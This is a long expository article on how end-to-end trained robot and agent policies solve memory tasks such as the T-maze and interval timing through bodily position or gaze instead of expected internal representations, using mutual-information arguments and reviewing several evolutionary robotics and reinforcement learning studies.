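# Learned shortcuts in end-to-end neural networks: how agents solve cognitive tasks without the representations designers expected

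## Trained networks and the representations designers expect

In a delayed response task, an animal or a machine perceives a cue and later, when the cue is no longer perceptible, has to make a choice that depends on it. Psychologists use such tasks to study short-term memory, and roboticists borrowed them. The usual robot version takes place in a T-shaped maze. The robot starts at the foot of the T and drives up a corridor, passing a light on its left or right. The light is out of range by the time the robot reaches the junction, where it has to turn towards the side where the light was. Ziemke and Thieme (2002), in *Neuromodulation of Reactive Sensorimotor Mappings as a Short-Term Memory Mechanism*, call this set-up the "road sign problem".

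A designer would expect the robot to need a memory, because at the junction the light is gone, the two arms look alike, and the correct turn depends on which side the light was on. The designer would presumably expect this memory to be an internal variable with one value for "left" and another for "right". Ziemke and Thieme note that experimenters typically assume the agent "remembers" the side of the light in some such way. Neuroscience gives this assumption some support. A review they quote describes cells in the prefrontal cortex that keep firing at a raised rate through the delay. The expected representation is the variable that a designer thinks a task requires, here the stored side of the light.

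Trained neural networks sometimes solve a task without the internal representation their designers expected. Either the robot's body or surroundings carry the information that the representation would have held, or a regularity in the task makes that information unnecessary. Experimental psychologists have long had to guard against the same thing in animals. In the rat experiments of *Age-Related Declines in Prefrontal Cortical Expression of Metabotropic Glutamate Receptors*, a rat presses one of two levers, waits, and then chooses between them. During the wait it must keep poking its nose into a food trough, partly because it could otherwise stand in front of the correct lever until the delay was over.

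### Policies, training and partial observability

A policy is the rule that turns what an agent observes into actions. Here the policy is a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. End-to-end training adjusts all the weights between raw sensor readings and motor commands, using only task performance. It may follow gradients, as in most deep learning, or it may use evolution, copying the best-scoring networks and randomly altering the copies. Either way, nobody specifies the intermediate steps. A programmer building the maze robot by hand would write a light detector, a one-bit store to remember the light, and a turning rule. End-to-end training scores only whether the robot arrives at the correct place, not whether it remembers the light.

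Whether a network can keep an internal record of the past depends on its architecture. A feedforward network computes its output only from its current input. Given one observation at a time, it is a memoryless policy, meaning that the same sensor readings produce the same action (or the same odds over actions) whatever happened before. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) calls such agents "reactive" and notes the advantage that they don't have to track an ever-growing set of possible histories. A recurrent network passes an internal state from one time step to the next. In the ordinary design, the activity of some neurons returns as extra input a step later, which can preserve a cue after it has gone. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are not recurrent but can also use the past because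 they take in a window of earlier inputs.

The T-maze is partially observable, meaning that the current observation does not contain everything needed to choose well. A video game seen one frame at a time is also partially observable, since a frame shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) formally define partial observability as the condition in which the latest observation and action predict what comes next less well than the full history does. They trace the T-maze's use in machine learning to Bakker, who tested long-term recall in recurrent networks with it in 2001.

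A theorem supports the designer's intuition. *The Act of Remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1994 result by Singh and others that under partial observability the best memoryless policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy with access to the history. The paper's own example is a small grid world with a cookie, a button and an invisible force that drags the agent downwards. The best plan is to press the button, which turns the force off, and then go for the cookie. But the agent cannot sense whether the force is on, so no memoryless policy solves the problem optimally.

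The theorem covers the worst case, however, and a given task may be far from it. Tao and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the performance of agents that receive more and less information about the state, with everything else roughly equal. They found that popular benchmarks can mislead. In simulated walking tasks with some readings hidden, recurrent networks more often than not beat memoryless networks that received the full state. If recurrence helped only by making up for the hidden readings, the recurrent networks should not have done better than networks that received everything. So a recurrent network's win alone is poor evidence that a task requires memory.

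### Where the information has to travel

We can use mutual information to say exactly what the maze demands. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2004), in *Tracking Information Flow through the Environment*, define it as the uncertainty about X minus the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

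Let c be the cue (light on the left or the right), a the final turn, and o everything the robot senses at the moment of turning. The two cues are equally likely, so an observer who has seen nothing has 1 bit of uncertainty about c. The mutual information I(c; a) is 1 bit if the robot always turns correctly, because the observer can then infer the cue from the turn, and 0 if the robot turns at random.

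Now suppose it is right 90% of the time, with errors equally common on both sides. An observer who sees the turn can guess the cue at odds of 90 to 10. The uncertainty left in that guess is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

so the turn carries about 0.53 bits about the light. This is the least that 90% accuracy can cost. A robot that never errs after a left light and errs a fifth of the time after a right one also averages 90%, and its turns carry about 0.61 bits. The price rises steeply towards the top: 75% accuracy needs only 0.19 bits, and 99% needs 0.92.

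For a memoryless policy the cue can affect the turn only through o, and no amount of processing can add information about the cue that o did not contain. Hence

I(c; a) ≤ I(c; o).

If the sensor readings at the junction are exactly the same after either light, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero, and the robot will be correct half the time however large its network is and however long it trains. One can also use the inequality to infer, without examining the network, that a memoryless robot that turns correctly in 90% of trials must have had at least 0.53 bits of information about the light in its sensor readings at the junction.

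Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, proved a more general limit of this sort. They asked whether a self-driving car with only cameras has a minimum collision rate that better software could not lower. Their ceiling on performance for a single decision depends on how much the sensors reveal about the state of the world and how well the agent could do if it ignored them. It applies to any policy, whether a network with billions of weights or a hand-written planner. If a correct turn in the maze scores 1 and a wrong turn scores 0, a robot that ignores its sensors averages 0.5. With that average and 0.53 bits of sensor information, their formula gives a ceiling of 0.90, the same figure reached from the opposite direction.

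The score an agent can reach without sensors usually gets too little attention. If the light stood on the left in 90% of trials, a robot that always turned left would be correct 90% of the time without sensing anything. Majumdar and colleagues describe a drone flying among obstacles placed so regularly that one fixed sequence of moves always avoids them, so even a very poor depth sensor is enough. It is therefore worth checking that a task requires sensor information before asking where a network stores it.

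A recurrent network adds an internal state h, and the turn can now depend on o and h together:

I(c; a) ≤ I(c; o, h) = I(c; o) + I(c; h | o).

The term I(c; o) is the information about the cue that the robot can sense at the junction, and I(c; h | o) is what its internal state adds. In some networks, including those of Ziemke and Thieme, the weights change during a run, so they are also part of h. A designer who expects a memory tacitly assumes that I(c; o) is zero and that h must supply all the information. The inequality only requires the sum of the two terms to be large enough.

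*Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (2026), which applies the same inequality to AI systems that adapt to their users, gives two cautions about this accounting. The right-hand side is only an upper limit, since a network may not use all the available information. High mutual information also does not guarantee success. A maze robot that always turned away from the light would have an I(c; a) of 1 bit but fail every trial.

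Sensor readings at the junction can carry information about a light that is out of range because of what the robot did earlier. While the light is still in view, even a memoryless robot can react to it, for instance by drifting towards one wall. Its position afterwards depends on the light, and what it senses at the junction depends on its position, so the information reaches the junction without the network storing it.

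Klyubin and colleagues showed this in a simple simulation. Their agent lived on an unbounded grid, with a sensor that pointed towards the source of a signal and a memory of between 2 and 13 possible states. They loaded the memory with a random value, let the agent move for 15 steps, and then erased the memory. At step 30, they measured how much information the memory held about the original value. Evolved controllers recovered information about it. Only the agent's position on the grid had changed, so the position must have carried the information across the erasure. Because the researchers had selected the controllers for this ability, the experiment shows that agents can store information in their position, but not how often ordinary task training would produce this behaviour.

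An agent can also solve the grid world with the cookie without internal memory. Toro Icarte and colleagues gave the agent a single external bit, which it could write at every step and which then appeared in its next observation. With that bit, a memoryless policy can solve the problem optimally, because the observation o now includes a record of the button press. Although such a policy exists, neither of the two standard learning algorithms they tried could learn to use the bit consistently.

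### Two strengths of "representation"

Much of the disagreement over whether a network "represents" something comes from using the word for both a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that the information is *readable*, meaning that someone could work it out from the network's internal activity. Researchers test this with probes, which are simple models trained on that activity. The strong claim is that the information is *used*, meaning that changing it would change the network's behaviour. Researchers test this by intervening on the activity.

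A probe can easily decode information that a network has not stored. For example, a memoryless robot might hug the left wall after a left light. At the junction, units in its network that respond to the left distance sensor will be active after left lights and quiet after right ones, so a probe could recover the side of the light from them with high accuracy. But the network's internal activity is a function of the current sensor reading, so it carries no information about the light beyond what is in that reading, and I(c; h | o) is exactly zero.

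Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, define representation so as to exclude such cases. They draw a comparison with a digital camera, whose internal states match the scene perfectly even though the camera has learned nothing that will affect what it does next. They count only the information about the environment that internal states hold beyond what the sensors currently show. In the maze, this is the term I(c; h | o).

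They then evolved agents that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The agents had four sensors with a gap in the middle, and only three of the eight possible sensor patterns showed whether a block was large or small. The blocks also fell diagonally, so an agent had to anticipate where they would land. Representation, as they defined it, increased over the generations and correlated with higher fitness. Training therefore does not always avoid internal representations. In this task, the sensor readings at any one moment often left a block's size unclear, and internal states came to supply the missing information.

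Even this stricter measure shows only what information is present. Its correlation with fitness makes it likely that the agent uses the information, but does not establish that any particular decision depended on it. A recurrent maze robot could encode the light perfectly in its internal state and still make its turn by following a wall.

### What counts as a shortcut

The common use of "shortcut" in deep learning goes back to Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020). Their paper, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. In their toy example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures arranged the same way but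 performed at chance when the positions changed, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Shape, location and even the number of white pixels would all have sorted the training pictures correctly. Nothing in the data indicated that shape was the intended feature, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". In their view, end-to-end training leaves room for such rules because it does not require the intermediate steps to be interpretable by humans.

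Geirhos and colleagues retell a similar, older story about rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in the walls' colour, which was surprising because rats have crude colour vision.

That definition requires a shortcut to fail under changed conditions, which leaves no name for a solution that the designer did not expect but that keeps working. A wider definition is more practical for trained agents: a shortcut is a solution that earns the training reward or score without the expected representation. Whether it also works under new conditions is a separate question that experiments must settle.

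Whether a shortcut is brittle or robust depends on which conditions change, as two possible strategies in the T-maze show. Suppose the robot always starts from exactly the same spot, and a left light deflects it slightly, so that it meets the far wall at a different angle than after a right light. A network could learn to turn based on that angle, but it would fail if the start shifted by a few centimetres. Now suppose the robot instead moves to the wall on the lit side and follows it. The wall leads round the corner into the correct arm from any starting point and after a corridor of any length. A recurrent network trained on short corridors might do worse in a long one if its stored cue faded on the way. However, a gap in the corridor wall would send the wall-following robot off course, while a robot with a memory would drive past the gap.

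To guard against brittle shortcuts, Ziemke and Thieme varied the robot's starting position by up to its radius, its starting angle between 70 and 110 degrees, and the position of the lights by up to the robot's diameter. One of their evolved controllers was capable of memory but still solved the simplest maze with a single fixed mapping from sensors to motors.

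## Maze robots that remember by where they are

Ziemke and Thieme evolved their controllers for a study of short-term memory, using a type of network that can store a cue by changing its own weights. Their robot was a simulated Khepera, a small research robot with two independently driven wheels. It had eight infrared sensors around its body that detected nearby walls, and a light sensor on each side. The simulator added random noise of up to 10% to the distance readings and wheel speeds, and up to 5% to the light readings and direction of travel.

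### A network that can rewrite its weights

At each time step, a set of weights W turned the sensor readings x into two motor speeds m. A second set U turned the same readings into the activity s of two "context units":

m = f(W·x)  and  s = f(U·x),

where f squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A "decision unit" then computed its own activity from s. If that activity reached 0.5, another part of the network calculated new values for W and U from s. Otherwise W and U stayed as they were.

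Unlike in an ordinary recurrent network, s does not return as an input at the next step, so only W and U can store information about the past inside the network. A controller whose decision unit never switches on is therefore a memoryless policy, even though its architecture allows memory.

Ziemke and Thieme evolved networks separately for each of six mazes, with 100 networks per generation and 1,000 generations. A network's score was the number of runs, up to 20, that its robot completed before it touched a wall, entered a dead end or used up its 400 time steps. The score did not include any measure of memory. The 20 best networks supplied the parents of the next generation, and each evolved number had a 5% chance of a random change.

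Two of the mazes have one light and four have two. Judging by the routes Ziemke and Thieme describe, a left turn at the first junction of a two-light maze leads straight to a goal, and only the right arm leads to a second junction. Reliable controllers evolved for all six mazes.

| Maze | Correct turns | When the evolved controller rewrote its weights |
|---|---|---|
| One light | Towards the light | Never |
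| One light, reversed | Away from the light | After a right light |
| One light before each junction | Towards each light | After a left light |
| One light before each junction, second reversed | Towards the first, away from the second | Up to three times, after lights and on meeting a wall |
| Both lights before the first junction | Towards the first, then towards the second | After a left light |
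| Both lights before the first junction, second reversed | Towards the first, then away from the second | Once per run, in most cases on meeting a wall |

### The simplest maze, step by step

In the simplest maze, after a light on the left, the robot followed the left wall all the way to the goal. After a light on the right, it drove on to the far wall of the junction and turned right there. Ziemke and Thieme give the route but not the weights of this controller, so readers have to infer how the light steered the robot. It is much clearer that the robot's position and heading held the cue, because with the weights fixed, the light could have changed nothing else by the time it was out of range.

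At the start of a run, nothing about the robot depends on which side the light is on. As the robot passes the light, its light sensors give different readings for a left light than for a right one. These readings produce different wheel speeds, so the robot leaves the lit stretch of corridor on a different course in each case.

From then on the light sensors are no help, and the robot's position relative to the left wall records the cue. The infrared sensors on the left respond to the wall, and the same fixed weights turn those responses into small steering corrections that keep the robot alongside it. Without these corrections, motor noise would soon blur the difference in position that records the cue.

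At the junction, the wall turns left, and a robot following it turns into the left arm. A robot on the other course keeps going until its front sensors respond to the far wall, which makes it turn right. Neither robot needs to remember anything once it is in an arm.

Randomizing the robot's starting position and heading did not prevent this trick because the randomization came before the light. By the time the robot reaches the junction, wall-following has evened out most of that variation, but the difference caused by the light remains. To remove information about the cue from the sensor readings at the junction, an experimenter has to disturb the robot's position after the light.

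In *Evolving Internal Memory for T-Maze Tasks in Noisy Environments*, Kim made the robot drive straight ahead until it reached the junction. Its controllers were finite state machines, which switch between a finite number of internal states, so Kim could look for the smallest memory that would solve the task. Controllers with a single state, which have no memory, turned correctly half the time. Two states were enough for a perfect score. One two-state machine had a default state for turning right and switched to a state for turning left when it sensed a light on the left.

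Kim adds that the task needs no memory if the robot is allowed to move freely in the corridor. So the same light, delay and junction test memory only if the robot cannot steer between the light and the junction.

Ziemke and Thieme report that *Self-organized modulation of a neural robot controller* (Bergfeldt and Linåker, 2002) found similar memoryless strategies, also with a network that could adjust its sensor-to-motor mapping when needed. Both studies came from the same laboratory and used closely related designs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. In *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*, Carvalho and Nolfi (2016), working in Rome with a different robot and simulator, also describe approaching the light and then following the nearby wall as an optimal solution to the simple T-maze.

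All these robots were simulated, so the trick might not work on a real one. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, warned that evolved controllers can come to depend on features of a simulation that have no counterpart in reality, and will then probably fail on a physical robot. Jakobi expected that behaviours that keep correcting themselves through feedback would cope better with a simulation's inaccuracies. Wall-following corrects itself in this way, so there is some reason to expect it to work on a physical robot.

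### Mazes where the robot did rewrite its weights

In the other five mazes, the decision unit switched on for at least some arrangements of the lights. The reversed one-light maze is the simplest case. After a left light, nothing changed inside the network, and the robot turned right when it met the far wall. While the robot was passing a right light, the activity of one context unit rose over a few time steps until the decision unit switched on. The new weights made the left wheel tend to run backwards, which biased the robot towards turning left, and it followed the left wall to the goal.

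A robot without memory could presumably solve this maze too, by veering away from the light and following the opposite wall. If so, the maze did not require the rewriting that evolution happened to produce here.

In the first maze with both lights before the first junction, the robot followed the right wall by default, which is correct when both lights are on the right. A left light, whether first or second, triggered a change of weights. The robot then veered slightly to the right and crossed the corridor diagonally. The angle at which it reached the far wall of the first junction depended on where the diagonal had begun, and therefore on which light had been on the left. The robot turned according to which of its front sensors responded first or most strongly. At the second junction it could always turn left, because the default wall-following already handled the only arrangement that calls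 for a second right turn.

The four arrangements of lights came up equally often and required three different routes, so specifying the correct route takes 1.5 bits. The robot stores about 0.8 bits of that in whether its weights have changed and the other 0.7 in its angle of travel. The angle seems more fragile because no wall keeps the robot on its diagonal. In a corridor much longer than those used in training, the robot would probably reach the junction at a misleading angle.

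In the second of these mazes, where the second light has the opposite meaning, the evolved robot took some odd routes. It began by driving straight. If the first light was on the left, the robot turned round to the right and drove back towards the dead end. There its front left sensor responded to the wall, which switched on the decision unit. The new weights made the robot follow the left wall back along the corridor, left at the first junction and on to the goal, and the second light made practically no difference.

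If both lights were on the right, the robot never turned round. Its front left sensor first responded to a wall in or just after the first junction, where the robot had turned right. The weights then changed exactly as before, and following the left wall now took the robot left at the second junction.

Only a right light followed by a left light produced a different set of weights. As the robot turned around at the left light, it sensed the first light again while facing a wall. Together these inputs activated both context units, and the resulting weights made the robot drive straight and turn right at junctions.

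So in three of the four arrangements, a wall, not a light, triggered the change of weights. The same new weights worked for a robot that needed to turn left immediately and for one that needed to turn right and then left. The two robots reached different goals because the new weights took effect at different places in the maze.

### What "not representational" can mean

Ziemke and Thieme conclude that their robots clearly have a short-term memory, but that it does not represent the lights in the traditional sense. They mean that no internal quantity corresponds to the light the way a neuron would if it fired throughout the delay after a left light but not after a right one. They describe the network's internal parameters as "anticipating future behavior rather than representing the past".

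Part of this cannot be right on a strong reading. The rewritten weights are still an internal state, and they determine how the robot turns later. In the last maze, one set of weights occurs only after a right light followed by a left one, and the other set occurs after the remaining three arrangements, so the final weights carry about 0.8 bits of information about the lights the robot passed. And although a wall usually triggered the change in weights, a light was often the earlier cause, since a robot that faced the dead end did so because of a left light.

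There is good support for the weaker claim that no part of the network has one value for "left light" and another for "right light", as the designer would expect. The weights after two left lights are the same as those after two right lights. The shortest accurate description of each of the two sets of weights is what the robot does next, either "follow the left wall" or "go straight and turn right at junctions".

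Whether a code for upcoming behaviour counts as a representation depends partly on how the word is used. Neuroscientists speak of such codes in animals, and Carvalho and Nolfi liken some of their own robots' internal neurons to cells in the rodent hippocampus that encode the route an animal is about to take. By that standard, the rewritten weights represent a future action, but not a light.

A test for sustained firing can also miss an internal record, because a network can keep a cue without any unit that stays on. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025), a study of more than 35,000 recurrent networks trained on delayed-cue tasks, describes memories held by groups of neurons that fire one after another. It also describes a role for limit cycles, in which activity repeats the same loop.

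The robot Blynel evolved in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning-Like Abilities for Robots* comes much closer to what a designer would expect. It had to find a reward zone in one arm of a T-maze, then return directly to it in four further trials. The robot went back to the start before each trial but its network kept its activity, so it could not use its position to remember the answer between trials. One hidden neuron ended the first trial at a very different level depending on where the reward was. When Blynel set that neuron's starting value by hand, the robot always turned left for values below −0.3 and always right for values above −0.1. Ziemke and Thieme report no equivalent intervention, such as swapping a robot's weights halfway along the corridor, although their step-by-step account of the weights makes it fairly clear what would happen.

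Even a task like Blynel's does not require permanent memory. In *Maze Navigation and Memory with Physical Reservoir Computers*, Johnson, Philippides and Husbands evolved controllers for a similar task out of simulated masses, springs and dampers. The successful controllers showed no sign of persistent memory. Earlier sensor input set the springs moving, and this movement apparently took about 45 seconds to fade, long enough to affect the turn at the junction.

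Memory units can also improve performance without storing what the designer had in mind. *Detour behavior in evolving robots* (Miglino, Denaro and colleagues, 1998) simulated Khepera robots that had to go round an obstacle to reach a target and could lose sight of the target on the way. Networks with memory units did better than networks without them, but Miglino and colleagues argue that the units need not have kept track of where the target was to produce this advantage. When a memoryless network senses nothing, its input is the same at every step, so it can only repeat one action. Memory units supply an input that changes over time, which can carry the robot through a series of movements until the target is visible again.

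The argument shows that an advantage from memory units is not evidence of a stored target position, but it does not rule one out. Ruling it out would require checking whether the units' activity depends on where the target was.

### Does remembering by position prevent memory from evolving?

If a robot can easily store a cue in its position, evolution may never produce an internal memory. Ollion, Pinville and Doncieux (2012), in *With a little help from selection pressures*, hypothesised that a score for completing a task does not necessarily reward the intermediate steps towards the ability the task requires. For example, a network that holds a cue for only half of the delay turns no better at the junction than one that does not hold it at all.

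To remedy this, Ollion and colleagues added a second objective that rewarded controllers for having a memory, alongside the usual one for solving the task. The new objective made no assumption about how a network should store information, so it did not push evolution towards a particular design. They tested it on a T-maze task that combined navigation with working memory. Lehman and Miikkulainen similarly argue in *Overcoming Deception in Evolution of Cognitive Behaviors* that evolution often settles on solutions without abilities such as memory, because these abilities often need neural structure that brings no immediate benefit.

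Carvalho and Nolfi accept this for the simple T-maze, where following a wall is already optimal, so memory cannot help. They dispute the more general view that once evolution finds a memoryless solution, it cannot reach a better one. They tested this view in a double T-maze with two coloured markers in the first corridor and four possible destinations. Corridor lengths varied, and the robot could start facing in any direction. No memoryless controller they evolved could fully solve this maze.

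The best memoryless robot succeeded in 71.7% of the trials, compared with a quarter for a robot that always went to the same destination. After two markers on the right, it was on the far right of the corridor when it reached the first junction. After a right marker and then a left one, it was near the middle. It turned right in both cases, but the turn from the middle was wider and took it to the left side of the second corridor, and from there it turned left at the next junction. Carvalho and Nolfi trained a small network to predict the robot's destination from only its sideways position and heading 40 cm before the first junction, and the network was right 84% of the time.

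The best robots with internal states succeeded in 92.8% of trials without recurrent connections between their internal neurons and 96.3% with them. In both cases, each internal neuron kept some of its own previous activity. These robots also used their position to keep track of the destination, and their internal states helped them line up more consistently before the markers and keep the different routes further apart.

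The researchers confirmed this by picking robots up and placing them where a robot bound for another destination would be. The memoryless robot and the one without recurrent connections went to the destination that matched their new position in 98% of cases. The recurrent robot returned to its original route 60% of the time. When they held it still for one second first, this fell to 20%, and after three seconds it never returned, so its internal memory was only a brief backup for its position.

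Carvalho and Nolfi give two reasons why evolution always arrived at this method. First, a robot that uses an internal memory to decide which way to turn still has to steer by its sensors to avoid the walls, and the two can conflict in the middle of a junction. A robot that relies on its position can use the same steering rules everywhere. Second, robots that start moving early towards the side where they will have to turn tend to do better. Over the generations, selection makes the turn start earlier, until there is no delay between the marker and the start of the turn.

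They then tried to force the robots to use memory. In one experiment they narrowed the corridors to 29 cm, for a robot 17 cm across. In another they repeatedly pushed the robot sideways and changed its heading at random moments. Both changes made the robot's position a poor way to store information, but neither led to good memory-based solutions. In the narrow corridors, most of the evolved robots could reach only one of the four destinations.

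Shoving the robots in only half of the trials worked better. The best robot from that experiment recovered from most displacements, even after being held still for three seconds. In the same run, the robots evolved to solve undisturbed trials before they evolved to recover from displacements. Carvalho and Nolfi take this as evidence that remembering by position helped the internal memory to evolve.

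That conclusion rests mainly on the best robot from ten runs, and the order of events in one run does not show that the first ability was necessary for the second. Only a minority of the runs with internal states in the main experiment came close to a perfect score, so memory did not evolve easily even there. The results do show that evolution can move from a memoryless solution to one that uses memory. In the double T-maze, the memoryless solution still made mistakes, and even a weak internal memory could raise the score by correcting some of them. In the simple T-maze there are no such mistakes to correct, so a researcher who wants internal memory to evolve there has to reward it separately or, as Kim did, stop the robot from steering.

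## Agents that store information in posture and gaze

A policy controlling a robot arm can store information about a cue by leaving the joints at different angles after different cues. In *Learning Deep Neural Network Policies with Continuous Memory States*, Zhang, McCarthy and colleagues (2015) report that feedforward policies could often complete tasks that seemed to require memory. They thought the policies were storing information in the robot's physical state, as a person might keep track of a number by counting on their fingers. The policy's input includes the robot's proprioceptive state (readings of its own joints, posture and speed), so if an earlier observation has changed the arm's posture, the network receives the changed posture at the next step.

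### Memory states

If a policy can use joints as a memory, it should also be able to use extra variables that have no physical counterpart. Zhang and colleagues called such variables memory states and added them to the state, the observation and the action:

x̃ = (x, h),  õ = (o, h),  ũ = (u, a).

Here x is the physical state of the robot and its surroundings, o is what the policy observes of it, and u is the command to the motors. The memory h is a short list of numbers, seven of them in the tasks with a robot arm. The policy reads h as part of its observation and changes it through the writing action a:

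h(t+1) = h(t) + a(t),

plus a tiny amount of random noise. If a is zero, the memory keeps its value, much as a joint stays where it is when nothing pushes it.

The network is still feedforward, but together with h it forms a recurrent network. One can rewrite any ordinary recurrent network in this form by letting a be the difference between its next internal state and its current one. The computation is the same, but h now counts as part of the robot's world instead of part of the network, which allows a different way of training the network.

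A policy does not automatically learn to use a memory it can write to. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' grid world, standard learning algorithms could not learn to use even a single external bit consistently. Zhang and colleagues instead used guided policy search. For each starting condition, a simple "teacher" controller learns to solve the task from that condition alone, with access to the full physical state. The network then learns to imitate all the teachers from its own observations, while a penalty keeps the teachers close to what the network can reproduce. Because the memory h is part of the state, the teachers also determine what values it should take.

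That is more help than training on task performance alone would give. The memory store was engineered, although nobody specified what the policy should write in it.

### Sorting pegs, and fitting plates through slots

In the first test, a simulated arm with seven joints had to put a peg into one of two holes. The policy received the position of the correct hole only at the first time step. A feedforward policy could have stored this information in the arm's movement by pushing hard towards the hole straight away. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues did not let the arm move until the second step.

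When the arm was frozen, its posture at the second step was the same for both holes. The term I(c; o) was therefore zero, and a memoryless policy could do no better than chance. The feedforward policy went to the same hole every time, so it succeeded in only one of the two conditions. The policy with memory states succeeded in both.

A standard LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, also failed, moving the peg to a point between the holes. It could have solved the task in theory, and Zhang and colleagues attributed the failure to the difficulty of training it. So a network that fails a memory task may still have had the capacity for memory.

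Freezing the arm at the start served the same purpose as Kim's rule that the maze robot must drive straight ahead. Zhang and colleagues do not report a comparison experiment in which the arm could move from the start, so the peg task does not show how well a policy could have done by leaning.

The second test was less restrictive. The robot had to push a plate or a bottle through a horizontal or vertical slot and then set it down in the right pose. The policy's 26 inputs described the arm's joints and two points on the held object, along with how fast each was moving. They did not include the slot's orientation, which the robot had to discover by touch. The feedforward policy succeeded in three of the four combinations but could not rotate the bottle to fit it through the horizontal slot. The recurrent networks got the objects through but could not position them accurately. Only the policy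 with memory states did both in every case.

Zhang and colleagues say this task illustrates how feedforward policies can "offload" memory onto subtly different joint angles and velocities. The evidence for that is weak because, as they acknowledge, a policy can also solve the task without memory by reacting to collisions. While the plate is pressed against the edge of the slot, the arm's current readings contain some information about the slot's orientation, so the policy doesn't need to store anything. The policy would be offloading memory only if the arm backed away and kept a different posture because of what it had hit. A success rate of three out of four is consistent with either explanation.

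One could tell them apart by recording the joint angles after the arm loses contact, checking whether they depend on the slot, and then moving the arm into the posture typical of the other slot. Carvalho and Nolfi ran an equivalent test on their maze robots by picking them up and putting them down elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues did not run such a test, and their remark about finger-counting is also based on experience with such policies, not measurement.

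The third task shows that an agent cannot always use its body as memory. An agent moving in a plane had to travel to a designated position and then return to where it had started. The feedforward policy could not find its way back. The task makes this failure nearly inevitable, because an agent that reaches the same position from every starting point can no longer use its position to determine where to return. It could in principle have preserved that information by stopping slightly short, on the side it came from, but it did not learn to do so.

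### Measuring time with a moving gaze

In a much better documented case, *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2019), Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues trained agents to reproduce a duration they had just experienced. The agent looked at a simulated screen and could act only by making small shifts of its gaze. Each trial began when it looked at a cross in the centre and a "Go" target appeared elsewhere. After a delay a red "Ready" cue flashed, and some time later a yellow "Set" cue. The agent then had to wait for as long as the time between the two cues before moving its gaze onto the Go target.

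The interval between Ready and Set, called the sample interval, was a randomly chosen multiple of 10 frames, from 10 to 100 (about 0.17 to 1.67 seconds at 60 frames per second). The agent earned a reward if the interval it produced was close enough to the sample interval. The tolerance started at 20 frames in either direction, narrowed to 12 after two rewards at that sample interval, and narrowed again after two more.

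These limits are generous for the short intervals, so an agent could sometimes succeed without measuring anything. An agent that always waited 55 frames would be within the 20-frame tolerance for four of the ten sample intervals, and within the 12-frame tolerance for only two. To do well across the whole range, an agent has to measure the sample.

A designer would expect the agent to need an internal clock and a memory of the clock's reading when the Set cue flashed. Deverett and colleagues trained two versions of the agent end to end. Both processed each frame with the same kind of image network, but one passed the result to an LSTM and the other to a feedforward layer with no access to earlier frames.

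The recurrent agent reproduced all ten intervals almost perfectly. It also reproduced untrained intervals, both between and beyond the trained values, so it had learned a general rule. The feedforward agent learned more slowly and was less accurate. Its responses to the same sample interval varied more, it overshot the shortest intervals and undershot the longest, and it did worse on new ones. But its average responses still followed the sample intervals closely, which is surprising because a feedforward network's internal activity doesn't record how long ago a cue flashed.

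Recordings of its gaze suggest how it did this. After the Ready cue, its gaze began moving along a fixed path. When the Set cue flashed, its gaze left that path and followed another to the Go target. The longer the sample, the further these movements extended.

A memoryless policy can produce such a path because each view triggers the movement that leads to the next view. For example, if the cross appears slightly to the left of where the agent is looking, the policy might shift the gaze slightly to the right. The cross then appears further to the left, which triggers another small shift. The gaze therefore moves at a regular pace, and its position indicates how long ago it started. The Set cue briefly changes the image, and the policy's response to the flash moves the gaze off the path. The remaining distance depends on how far the gaze had moved before the flash.

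The two paths should run through mostly different parts of the screen. If they shared a point, the policy would receive the same image on both paths but have to keep measuring on one and head for the target on the other.

After the flash, the position of the gaze is the only record of the sample interval. Recording which of ten equally likely intervals occurred takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, compared with 1 bit for the light in the simple T-maze. Ten gaze positions are much harder to keep distinct than left and right, and any unsteadiness makes neighbouring intervals harder to tell apart. That would explain the wide spread of the responses, and may also explain why they leaned towards the middle of the range. Deverett and colleagues fitted a model, originally developed for humans and monkeys, in which the best guess after a noisy measurement lies closer to the average interval than the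 measurement does.

They call this strategy "autostigmergy". Stigmergy is coordination through changes to the environment, as when one animal responds to what another has left behind. The term fits loosely, because the agent changed only the direction it was looking in, which is closer to a posture than to a mark left on the screen.

### How far the gaze recordings go

Deverett and colleagues recorded the agent's gaze and averaged it over rewarded trials. They did not report moving the gaze, holding it still, or checking whether the agent's errors resulted from deviations in the gaze's path.

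NeurIPS (2019) accepted the paper and published its reviews. One reviewer proposed forcing the agents to keep looking at the cross until the Set cue, and predicted that the feedforward agent would then fail almost completely while the recurrent one would be unaffected. The reviewer was satisfied with the reply, but the published paper does not include this experiment. Another reviewer pointed out that moving the fixation target would make the strategy useless, since it depends heavily on the layout of the screen.

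The missing intervention experiment matters less for the feedforward agent, because the architecture already rules out most of the alternatives that an intervention would normally have to exclude. The network has no internal state, so it can only get the elapsed time from the current frame. According to the task description, nothing on the screen changes between the cues, which leaves the agent's gaze as the source of that information. An intervention would still have been useful to confirm that nothing else in the simulation revealed the elapsed time, and to show which features of the view the policy used.

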